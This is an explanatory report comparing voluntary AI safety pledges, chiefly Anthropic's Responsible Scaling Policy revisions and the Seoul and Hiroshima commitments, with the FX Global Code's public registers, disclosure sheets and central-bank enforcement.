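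Other companies had similar terms before Anthropic's rewrite. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser clause. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

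OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three to hold a company to. It starts from a full set of requirements and applies only after a public event, the release of a competitor's model. An outsider could also check whether OpenAI had announced the adjustment. Google DeepMind names no triggering event, and Anthropic's terms depend on evidence that mostly only Anthropic will have. But each company decides for itself whether its conditions are met.

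The FX Global Code contains no such clause, so a bank can't use a rival's abuse of last look as a reason to abandon the rules on it. A bank that follows those rules may lose some profit, whereas an AI company that holds back may fall behind for good, or at least fears that it will.

### Critics and defenders

A post from inside Anthropic, *responsible scaling policy v3*, defended the new policy on the day of its release. It argued that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was making commitments it couldn't later abandon.

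Williams and Freund were less forgiving, pointing out that many people had understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. People have some reason to trust its new commitments less now. A company shouldn't get credit for a bold promise and then rely on the fine print when the promise becomes inconvenient.

They also worried that if a Risk Report admitted to an unacceptable risk and then justified going ahead, it would attract much less attention than a pause. If Anthropic had stopped work, the public and governments would have had good reason to believe the danger was real. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and might now weaken their own promises without adding the new reports.

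Even so, Williams and Freund, who at first reacted rather negatively, came to a more positive view. They thought it better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to leave in place a promise it would break, and they valued the new reports and roadmap. The loss of the promise also troubled them less than it did other critics, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. This defence is fairly damning, because if well-informed observers didn't believe the promise, it can't have reassured anyone who understood it.

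### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy again in April (twice), May and July 2026. Version 3.1 responded to readers' requests for clearer wording and made explicit that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when the policy's terms about competitors don't require it. The company was always free to do this, so the statement adds little that anyone could enforce.

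Other changes tightened the policy in some places and loosened it in others. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show the completely unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance. The company had grown, and it wanted to restrict access to its most sensitive information.

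The threshold for automated research changed twice. Version 3.1 clarified that it refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the threshold is meant to detect a runaway acceleration.

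This distinction is reasonable, but it also shows how much a safety pledge can depend on a definition controlled by the company that wrote it. Anthropic does publish each version with a list of changes, and usually a marked-up copy, so outsiders can see exactly what it removed and more easily criticise the weakening of the pledge.

Anthropic has so far done much of what its new policy requires. It published a Risk Report alongside version 3.0 of the policy and another in August (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). In October it announced that it had built an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of the target date (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). The goal was demanding, since the system had to match all the outside testers in the company's reward programme combined, but Anthropic set the goal itself and judged whether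 it had met it.

Outsiders have disagreed with some of Anthropic's judgements. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had access to a private version of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

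### A threshold met and a model delayed

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the statement from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before the announcement, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

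Before February 2026, a finding like this would have tested Anthropic's promise to pause. The company would have needed the safeguards for that level, which it had never fully defined, or it would have had to stop or use the escape clause. Under the current policy, the finding leads to extra safety work and possibly outside review. The terms about competitors probably also apply, but they are unlikely to force a delay while competitors are close behind.

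On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had then delayed its next model anyway, putting off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

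Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It adopted an experimental rule for its own research as well. After training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help make future models more capable.

This is the clearest case so far of an AI company giving something up for safety. Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay cuts Anthropic's lead nearly in half.

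The delay is weaker evidence that pledges work, because no pledge required it. Anthropic chose it, set its length and can end it. The new measures also hadn't entered the company's Responsible Scaling Policy by 2 December, when its updated policy page still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest (Anthropic, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalise over time.

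The same essay shows how far the company's position has moved. Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The old policy had at least tied stopping to particular capabilities and safeguards. He also wanted the industry to slow down, as he had that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and he proposed laws to control its pace. This fits the argument for version 3.0, that no company can safely hold back alone.

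Many people think Anthropic is still moving much too fast. On 18 November, the day before the share sale, critics led by the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The sale raised more than $81 billion. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He accepted that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but said that at other times it doesn't.

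### Which tests do the pledges pass?

The pledges easily pass the first test, which is whether companies sign them. The latest example is the accord on "super intelligence" that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. It is also voluntary, although the government was considering giving it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

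Renewal is a narrow fail. Anthropic updates its framework often and openly, but the most important update removed the hardest promise.

AI companies have only partly acted as promised. Several have tested their models, published reports and built safeguards that they might otherwise have put off. But the average signatory could document only about half of its White House commitments, and many frameworks are too vague to tell whether the company has followed them.

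No AI pledge has clearly passed the fourth test, which is whether a company keeps its pledge when doing so is costly. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards come closest, but the company found their cost reasonable. Anthropic had also promised to pause, but it dropped that promise before keeping it became expensive. It did accept a costly delay in November, but it had never promised that delay.

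## What does a public register show, and who checks that promises are kept?

Public registers for the FX Global Code show which firms have signed and how recently. The registers' operators don't check whether those firms keep their promises. Checking is left mostly to clients, who can compare a dealer's claims with records of their own trades. An AI company's customers have much less evidence to examine, because most of the important safety work happens before a model reaches them. Checking that work requires an outsider with special access or an employee who is willing to talk about it.

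### How the registers fit together

The GFXC launched its Global Index on 29 May 2018, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *GFXC launches global index of public registers* (2018). The index collects data from the 19 registers named in the GFXC's *Participating Public Registers* but doesn't store Statements of Commitment itself. The registers' hosts include the BIS, the settlement company CLS, the trading platform EBS and the bankers' association of Mauritius. A firm sends its Statement to a host that accepts firms of its kind, and anyone can then find it with a single search of the index.

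The search works because every host follows the rules in the GFXC's *Global Index of Public Registers* (2021). A register must use the standard Statement from the Code, in English or another language. It must also publish a data file in a common format, with the same details for each firm:

- the firm's name, with a link to its Statement
- the type of firm, from a list of 16
- the month in which the register first admitted the Statement
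- the day on which the firm most recently signed
- any Disclosure Cover Sheets, the standard summaries of a dealer's or platform's practices
- the name of the register, which helps to filter out firms that appear on more than one

The admission date never changes, but the signing date moves forward each time a firm renews. Anyone who compares the signing date with the dates of the Code's revisions can work out which version the firm signed. Three entries from the BIS's *Central Bank Register* show the range:

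| Institution | First admitted | Latest signature | Code in force at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | October 2018 | 17 June 2025 | December 2024 version |
| Bank for International Settlements | October 2018 | 30 May 2022 | July 2021 version |
| National Bank of Angola | April 2021 | 22 October 2020 | Before both revisions |

Only four of the first ten institutions in the register's alphabetical list had signed since the December 2024 revision. The BIS was not one of the four, although it hosts the register and its governors commissioned the Code. A trading partner can see when an institution signed and ask about it. But an old date doesn't prove that the institution ignores the newer principles, and the register lets central banks keep their entries without renewing.

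The index also lets a fund see when its bank is missing. If a search finds nothing, the bank has either not signed or not published its Statement on a participating register, and the fund should be able to find out which with one email. Before 2018 the fund would have had to search separate registers or ask every bank it dealt with.

Withdrawals are harder to spot because central banks can have their Statements removed from the BIS register at any time, and the common data file has no entry for a firm that has left. Readers need an old copy of the list to tell a firm that withdrew from one that never signed.

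The biggest gap in a public register is that it does not show how firms behave. The GFXC does not expect a register to verify that a Statement is accurate or to monitor whether the firm adheres to the Code. The firm has no duty to report or undergo an audit either, so an entry relies entirely on the firm's own word. A bankers' association could hardly inspect a dealing room, and few organisations would volunteer to host a register if they had to answer for every firm on it.

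Trading platforms can pass on the same unverified information. The London Stock Exchange Group's *Multi-Dealer Platform Disclosure Cover Sheet* (2025) covers whether its platforms identify users that have signed the Code. Users have to tell the platform if their status changes.

### What a dealer discloses

A Statement commits a dealer to good practice in general terms, but a client needs to know what the dealer does with a particular order. The GFXC's *Liquidity Provider Disclosure Cover Sheet* covers some of this with tick boxes. The dealer states whether it ever uses last look, whether its price check is symmetrical, and its shortest and longest decision times in milliseconds. It also states whether it ever pre-hedges, whether clients can refuse this on an individual order, and whether it shares clients' trading data with third parties.

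In answer to one question, a dealer can state that it never trades during the last look window, or that it does so only under the "cover and deal" exception that the Code permits. A dealer that trades in the window without meeting the exception's conditions has no accurate option to choose, so it would have to lie or leave the question blank. Either would be useful evidence if a client later found out about the trading.

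These answers are specific enough to test. ANZ, an Australian bank, disclosed a last look window of 0 to 14 milliseconds with no additional hold time, according to FX Markets' *New year, new disclosures*. A client that regularly waits 80 milliseconds for an answer from a dealer with that policy has specific grounds for complaint. FX Markets linked several banks' decisions to publish their sheets to a wider move away from additional hold times, but the banks may simply have found the sheets easier to publish after dropping the practice.

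### How a client can catch unfair rejections

Clients test such claims through transaction cost analysis, which compares the price and treatment they received with what the market offered at the time. The GFXC's 2021 guidance on last look suggests checking, among other things, for response times longer than the dealer disclosed.

Suppose a fund sends a dealer 2,000 requests over three months, each to buy €1 million. The dealer's cover sheet gives a maximum window of 15 milliseconds and a symmetrical price check. The dealer rejects 95 requests, or just under 5%, which looks ordinary. The fund then matches each request with an independent record of market prices:

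| Euro's price before the dealer answered | Requests | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rose sharply | 100 | 90 |
| Fell sharply | 100 | 5 |
| Barely moved | 1,800 | 0 |

A symmetrical check would have rejected about as many trades after the euro fell as after it rose. The dealer rejected 90 trades after the price rose, but held the fund to its original price on 95 of the 100 trades where the euro had become cheaper. If it had rejected 90 of those too, the fund could have bought the euros elsewhere for less on 85 more trades. At $0.0002 per euro, or $200 a trade, it would have saved another $17,000.

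The timing supports the same conclusion. The dealer took 4 milliseconds on average to accept a trade and 60 to reject one, four times its stated maximum. It seems to be waiting to see where the price goes.

The fund shouldn't treat this as proof yet, because it doesn't know the dealer's exact tolerance or price estimate, and its own timings may include network delays. Its next step is to ask the dealer for an explanation. Since the July 2021 revision, dealers should keep records of why they rejected electronic trades, according to the GFXC's *Outcomes of the 3-year Review of the FX Global Code*. The fund can also send similar orders to another dealer and compare the results.

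A worse price for the client after a rejection is weaker evidence by itself. An honest dealer also rejects trades because the price has moved, so the client's next price will tend to be worse after its rejections too. The fund needs to compare the dealer's rejections when prices rise with those when prices fall, or compare one dealer with another.

All of this takes data that a small fund may not have. A fund that makes 20 trades a month would see about one rejection a month at the same rate, and would need more than eight years to collect 95. It might also lack precise timestamps or anyone with time to study them. According to Euromoney's *FX*, an older Greenwich Associates survey of buy-side traders found that 58% of currency trading desks used transaction cost analysis, but the benefits were hard to quantify.

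The GFXC has tried to help clients evaluate execution algorithms, programs that split a large order into many small trades, after feedback that this was hard to do. Its *Transaction Cost Analysis (TCA) Data Template* (2021) sets out the data that providers should give clients. A standard format helps, but clients still have to do the analysis.

### Why so few firms fill in the cover sheets

The cover sheets would help smaller clients most, since reading a form takes much less work than analysing thousands of trades. But in December 2025 the GFXC's working group on data described adoption by dealers and platforms as relatively low, according to the GFXC's *Minutes* (2025). Only a modest number of firms had updated their sheets to cover the sharing of client data. The group made awareness a priority for 2026 but reported low adoption again in June, according to the GFXC's *Minutes* (2026).

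The group blamed this partly on the sheets being voluntary, but the Statement is also voluntary, and the index lists more than 1,500 Statements. Effort is also an unlikely reason, because the GFXC's *Disclosure Cover Sheets* guidance estimates that a sheet should take less than a month to complete, while firms in the 2023 survey took about ten months to adopt the Code.

A more convincing reason is that central banks and some trading platforms ask firms for a Statement, while hardly anyone seems to insist on a cover sheet. The sheet is also riskier for a dealer, because a client can check a figure such as a maximum window of 15 milliseconds, whereas the Statement's promise of "appropriate steps" is hard to disprove.

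Firms may share a completed sheet only with clients who ask, and its links may lead to documents that are not public. The GFXC considers an annual review of the sheet good practice, but nobody enforces it.

### What the AI lists show

AI has no equivalent of the Global Index. Twenty companies made the Seoul commitments, so a search engine for signatories would add little. A record of which promises each company currently endorses would be more useful, and the existing lists provide only part of it.

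The UK government's list of Seoul signatories shows who agreed. The government published it on 21 May 2024 and last updated it on 7 February 2025, when it added more companies. The list therefore can't reflect later events, such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) looks at what companies wrote after signing, and compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by March 2025. This is more informative than a list of names because it covers how each company plans to test its models and respond to danger. But such a comparison goes out of date quickly. Anthropic alone has issued six new versions of its policy since the end of March 2025.

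The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the closest thing to a register with rules. It collects reports from companies on how they apply the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD may remove a company from its list for missing the deadline, giving false information or acting inconsistently with its report.

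The currency registers have no common rule this strict. A central bank can stay on the BIS register with a signature from 2020, while a company that last reported to the OECD in 2025 could lose its place.

OECD staff confirm that a company comes from an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work, but they don't check the substance of its report. Somebody else would have to discover that an answer was false before the OECD could remove the company for it.

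The early reports were also difficult to compare. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first 24, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models, and the other ten mixed the two. About a third of the reports referred back to their own earlier answers instead of giving complete ones. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues recommended stronger verification.

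The OECD launched a simpler version, with more tick boxes, in May 2026. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere (OECD, 2026). A preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro had also pledged, so the exercise now reaches far beyond frontier AI. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. At least 20 of the organisations that had pledged had therefore not yet reported.

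Anthropic was not on the published list of pledges, although it had taken part in the first round with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (Hersey, 2025, *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*). It could still file a report without having pledged one, so its absence from the list doesn't amount to a refusal. With a standard annual entry for each company, readers wouldn't have to guess what an absence means.

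### What a common dated statement would add

AI companies could borrow the currency market's one-paragraph statement and its two dates with very little effort. Each company would sign the same text once a year and whenever it changed its framework. The statement would name the version of the framework in force, confirm that the company had followed it since the last statement, and list any exceptions and any promises the company had removed. A public page would show when each company first signed, when it last signed, and which version it signed.

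Such a page would have been useful in February 2026, when Anthropic published its new policy. The policy came with a list of changes, but anyone who wanted to know how it affected the Seoul promise had to compare long documents. With a common statement, the company would have had to either sign again under its new terms or leave an old date beside a new policy. The page would also have shown a blank in place of a link for any company that had never published a framework.

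The statement would also make a senior person at the company answer for a specific signed claim, such as that the company completed every test its framework required between two dates. That claim is easier to disprove than a vague one about taking safety seriously.

It would not make the promises equally strong, because each company would confirm only that it had followed its own rules. A company with a weak framework would find the statement easier to sign. A date also would not fix the vague commitments that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found in the companies' policies.

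### Why AI customers can't do the checking

A currency client is directly involved in the conduct it wants to check. It sends the request, receives the answer and can record the time of both. If the dealer cheats, the client loses money, and the cheating may recur often enough to show up in the data.

An AI company's customers see only the finished product. They can check whether the company published a report on a new model, and they can try to make the model produce something dangerous. But they can't see whether the company tested the model properly before release, how many employees could copy the weights, or what the company did with a more powerful model that it never released. The public learned of Anthropic's recent training delay because its chief executive announced it. Customers would not have noticed if Anthropic had decided against the delay.

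Unlike a bad exchange rate, the dangers covered by the safety frameworks don't show up in ordinary use, so a customer couldn't compile a table like the fund's. A hospital could use a model every day for a year without learning whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Any harm would also fall largely on people who weren't customers.

### Outside reviewers

Outsiders can check more if the company gives them access. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 and its reasoning before release, and answered questions about how it had developed the model. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its legal and communications staff required approval of METR's account before publication. Readers can't tell whether they removed anything important.

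METR also had private access when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR relies mainly on donations and has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

Outside researchers have also begun to test the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. Customers could not do this, because the agents work inside the company.

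Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains unusually detailed rules for outside reviews. Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the company's board receiving it, redacted only where the law requires or to protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning, its conclusions and whether it was right to withhold material from the public. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review. As written, these rules give reviewers more freedom than METR had with GPT-5.

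The policy requires such a review in only two situations. In the first, the Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold for automated research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't assess the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether both conditions apply. In the second, the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which may be private. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this work.

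The independence rules are fairly strict about ownership and personal ties. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved must have no close relationships with its staff. The policy is looser about income, and it doesn't specify who pays for the review. Reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success, so an organisation that earned half its income from AI companies might still qualify, even though the risk of losing that income would give it a good reason to soften its conclusions.

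### Government institutes

A government institute avoids this problem because taxpayers pay for it. Its staff may also have security clearances and knowledge of weapons that a private reviewer lacks. But unless a law requires access, it too depends on the company's cooperation.

At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). At first, only the government and the companies could have known this. A public register would have shown that all four had made the promise, but not whether they had kept it.

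Cooperation later improved. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the UK AI Security Institute had tested its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute used unreleased prototypes and a version of a model without its usual refusals. It reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its systems in response. This check went much deeper than any a currency client can make on a bank, but the public learned of it mainly from OpenAI, which chose what to describe.

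### Auditors

An auditor's task is narrower. Anthropic's policy requires the company to have a third party assess, about once a year, whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The auditor might confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time and showed the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. The auditor would not have to decide whether the risk was acceptable, because the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

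An audit is still worth having, because it could find procedural lapses like the late round of tests that Anthropic admitted to. Anthropic chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, as companies do for audits of their financial accounts. The policy doesn't require the result to be published.

In the currency market, the Global Foreign Exchange Committee asks for even less. It takes no position on whether firms should have their adherence to the Code audited, and suggests only that they may add the Code to audits they already carry out.

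### Employees

Employees often know of a broken promise before any reviewer does. The FX Global Code asks firms to give staff a confidential way to report improper behaviour without fear of retaliation. Staff can also report to the authorities, but not to the GFXC, which can't investigate.

Checking a pledge can depend heavily on insiders. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Customers had no way to check this, and OpenAI would probably still appear to have kept the promise if people who had worked there had not spoken up. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead the research team, resigned and complained publicly that it had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving the promised share.

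Speaking out can cost employees money. Until that same month, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees who criticised the company with the loss of shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public.

Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and can send the report to someone other than the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The board receives an update every quarter. If a report proves correct and involves a serious safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, but it does not have to tell the public.

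The 200 or more employees who see the full Risk Report are therefore an important check. They don't need anyone's permission to compare it with the public version and with what they see at work. But many AI company employees own shares in their employer, a financial interest that would disqualify them as outside reviewers under Anthropic's rules.

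## Can customers and trading partners enforce a pledge?

Customers and trading partners can get a firm to sign a pledge if the firm wants their business and believes it will lose that business by not signing. A few central banks did this with currency dealers in 2018. Many private firms expected to do the same, but in a 2023 survey only about one in eight said they would reduce or stop trading with a firm that hadn't signed. AI companies also depend on customers, suppliers and investors, some of whom have pressed for changes. But the biggest public fight was with a customer that wanted fewer limits on how it could use a model.

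### The central banks' deadline

In May 2018 the Reserve Bank of Australia gave the dealers it traded with until the end of the month to provide a signed Statement of Commitment to the FX Global Code. Boge warned that any dealer that didn't would lose the bank's business, and said that other central banks were taking the same approach. The previous July, Debelle had told firms they had 12 months to sign or central banks would stop dealing with them, according to East & Partners' *RBA’s Debelle warns of FX code of conduct non-compliance* (2017).

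*Buyside Urged to Help Fix FX* (Basar, 2017) reports that Chris Salmon of the Bank of England made a similar threat on the day the Code came out. But the governors' joint statement, which the BIS published that day, set only an expectation. Each central bank then chose its own terms, many of them much softer than Australia's.

South Africa's requirements were at least as strict. From 1 September 2018, its central bank would trade currencies only with firms that had publicly endorsed the Code, according to the South African Reserve Bank's *Reserve Bank announces establishment of South African Foreign Exchange Committee*. Sweden's central bank makes new counterparties certify their adherence before their first trade but says only that it "expects" a signed Statement from existing ones, according to the Riksbank's *Foreign Exchange Global Code*. When Danmarks Nationalbank assesses the banks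 it trades with to hold the krone steady against the euro, following the Code is one of its five criteria.

Elsewhere, central banks published their expectations without saying what would happen to a dealer that ignored them. Potter's *The Foreign Exchange Global Code* (2017) explained that the New York Fed revised its policy on counterparties in 2017 to emphasise the Code. The Swiss National Bank (2025) expects its regular counterparties to comply with the Code. In its *Foreign Exchange Global Code of Conduct*, the Central Bank of Ireland merely encourages its counterparties to show the same commitment to the Code as it does.

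The Bank of England's language has become gentler. In 2018 it expected regular counterparties to commit to the principles, according to Finance Magnates' *UK Central Bank Signs FX Global Code, Prime Brokers Next in Line*. When it renewed its own Statement in June 2025, it used the words "strongly encourages" instead (Bank of England, 2025). A central bank may be blunter with a dealer in private, but judging by the published terms, Boge's claim that others were taking the same approach was only partly true.

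### Did anyone lose business?

There seems to be no public case of a central bank dropping a dealer for refusing to sign. The Reserve Bank of Australia wouldn't deal with counterparties that hadn't signed, but it had none to drop because all of them had signed by October 2018, Debelle said in the bank's *Transcript of Question & Answer Session Panel Participation at the Sibos 2018* (2018).

South Africa's deadline had a less clear result. Local dealers had considered asking for more time, but the South African Foreign Exchange Committee dropped the idea in July 2018 because the dealers were confident they would be ready. Four weeks after the deadline, the central bank's foreign counterparties had signed (South African Foreign Exchange Committee, 2018), but two smaller banks in the region had not. The minutes of the committee's December meeting don't mention the two banks, so it isn't clear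 whether they later signed, lost the central bank's business or had never had any.

The local dealers had all signed by then, but they were still working out a plan for complying. They were supposed to do that before signing, so a deadline can evidently lead firms to sign too early.

The threat worked well, which is a little surprising because a central bank is often a small customer. Debelle admitted that the Reserve Bank of Australia's currency business was "not that large", but he thought a dealer would care more about the damage to its reputation if the bank threw it off its list. He agreed with the panel's moderator that the same threat would be a different matter coming from BlackRock, the huge American asset manager.

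Dealers also had to do very little to avoid the threat, and the same signature satisfied every other central bank and client that wanted one. A dealer that signed to keep trading with the central bank in Sydney had also met the softer expectations in London and Zurich. One or two strict central banks could therefore get any global dealer that wanted to trade with them to sign, even if the rest did nothing.

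Even strict central banks can make exceptions. Debelle said that when the Reserve Bank of Australia was intervening in the market, buying or selling currency to influence the exchange rate, it would not stop to check whether the firm it was trading with had signed the Code. This exception has probably done the Code little harm, since the bank had last intervened about ten years before he spoke. Denmark's central bank, by contrast, includes the Code in its criteria for choosing the banks it trades with when it intervenes, perhaps because it intervenes to maintain a fixed exchange rate and can choose those banks in advance.

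Central banks can also use their position to get firms that signed the Code to renew their commitment. After the Code was revised in December 2024, the Nordic central banks checked their counterparties' adherence over the summer and autumn of 2025, according to minutes published by Danmarks Nationalbank (2025). The New York Fed has renewed its own commitment and has said it expects its counterparties to do the same.

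### What private firms said they would do

Central banks hoped that other firms would copy them. Keith Sedergreen, speaking from the audience at Debelle's 2018 panel, called this a "waterfall effect", in which banks that had signed would deal only with other signatories, and those firms would then question their own service providers.

An early survey made this look likely. In September 2017 the GFXC sent questions to more than 500 firms, and 358 replied. About 80% of those required or expected their counterparties to use the Statement. GFXC (2017) listed among its headline findings that most participants expected to reduce or stop trading with firms that didn't sign, and Boge repeated this in his speech.

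The headline overstates what the survey established. Only the 290 firms that required or expected a Statement were asked what they would do without one, and according to the GFXC's commentary, "a majority" of those firms would scale down business. A bare majority of 290 is 146 firms, or 41% of all 358. The headline would be right only if at least 180 of the 290 (62%) had given that answer.

The GFXC's 2023 survey found far less appetite for a fight. Of 333 firms, 25 (7.5%) required their counterparties to have signed a Statement and 170 (51%) expected it without requiring it. The GFXC asked these 195 firms how they would respond if a counterparty fell short:

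| Response | Firms | Share of the 195 asked | Share of all 333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide case by case | 93 | 48% | 28% |
| No effect on the relationship | 52 | 27% | 16% |
| Reduce currency trading until it signs | 22 | 11% | 7% |
| Stop trading until it signs | 19 | 10% | 6% |
| Other | 9 | 5% | 3% |

In total, 41 firms said they would stop or reduce trading, which is 21% of those asked but only 12% of the whole sample. Twenty-five firms said they required a Statement, but only 19 said they would stop trading without one, so at least six had a requirement that they wouldn't enforce by stopping trading.

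The 12% could be too low, because a firm that decides case by case may sometimes take a hard line. If all 93 of those firms did so every time, the share would rise to 40%, but that is very unlikely. In response to a separate question, 94 of 262 firms said they had taken adherence into account in their policies on counterparties, or planned to. This is milder pressure, and might involve only an extra question on a form.

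The two surveys can't be compared directly, and some of the drop may come from asking different firms. In 2023, 45% of respondents were taking part for the first time. Around 60% of the 2017 respondents had heard of the Code through the central banks' committees or the group that helped draft it, so they were probably keener on it than the market as a whole. But a fall from more than half of the firms asked to about a fifth is large, and there are good reasons to think much of it was real.

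### Why the threats weakened

In 2017 it was easy to promise to stop trading with non-signatories, because the Code was four months old, firms still had time to sign, and nobody had to name a partner they would drop.

By 2023 most of the big dealers had signed, so the threat had already produced much of its effect. The firms that had not signed were mainly on the buy side, and they were the dealers' customers. A pension fund can drop a bank and take its trades to another, but a bank that drops a pension fund loses income.

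A bank that insists on a signature may lose more than the currency business. Suppose it earns $100,000 a year from a fund's currency trades and $2 million from looking after the fund's shares and bonds. If the fund takes offence, the bank could lose all $2.1 million a year over a one-paragraph document. A rival that doesn't insist would gladly take the account. If every bank insisted, the fund would have nowhere else to go, but each bank does better if it lets the others insist.

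At the 2018 panel, Fred DiCicco of Bank of New York Mellon said the bank expected its counterparties to sign but had "not made it compulsory", and that it dealt case by case with those that hadn't. He said a bank had to consider how much other business it did with a firm, and whether to disrupt the relationship when the firm had behaved properly in the past. Seven years later, some Nordic banks were still telling clients about the Code without requiring them to adhere to it, according to minutes published by Norges Bank (2025).

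DiCicco's second point is a fair defence of the banks. A signature is only a rough sign of how a firm behaves, and a bank that has traded with a client for years has better evidence. It would be odd for the bank to drop a well-behaved client for not signing while keeping a signatory that behaves badly.

### Asking questions without signing

A client can also threaten to leave over how a dealer behaves, whether or not the dealer has signed. Debelle thought this threat had become much more credible since the scandals. In the past, a client that was "getting ripped off" by one dealer could expect much the same treatment from another. Once some dealers behaved better, the client could move to one of them.

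The Code helps here because it gives the client an agreed standard to quote, even if the client hasn't signed it. Boge advised firms that weren't ready to sign the Code to at least use it to hold their dealers to account. Debelle (2019) told them to search the GFXC's index and ask any counterparty missing from it why it hadn't committed. In 2018 he had said he wouldn't expect a company that traded only occasionally to sign. For such a company, the Code was mainly a guide to how its bank should treat it and what it shouldn't ask the bank to do.

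A company treasurer could start by asking which parts of the bank the Statement covers. DiCicco said Bank of New York Mellon's Statement covered its trading desks around the world but not its payments business. A company whose bank converts currency while sending a payment abroad might see the bank's name on the register and wrongly assume that the Statement covers the conversion. The treasurer could then ask whether the bank adds a delay during last look, whether it trades ahead of large orders, and how it sets its mark-up.

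Vague answers from a dealer are a warning sign. In 2019 Debelle complained that some dealers' disclosures amounted to a claim that they could do whatever they wanted as long as they had warned the client. He thought this violated the spirit of the Code. A client that knows what Principle 17 allows is better able to object than one that only feels badly treated.

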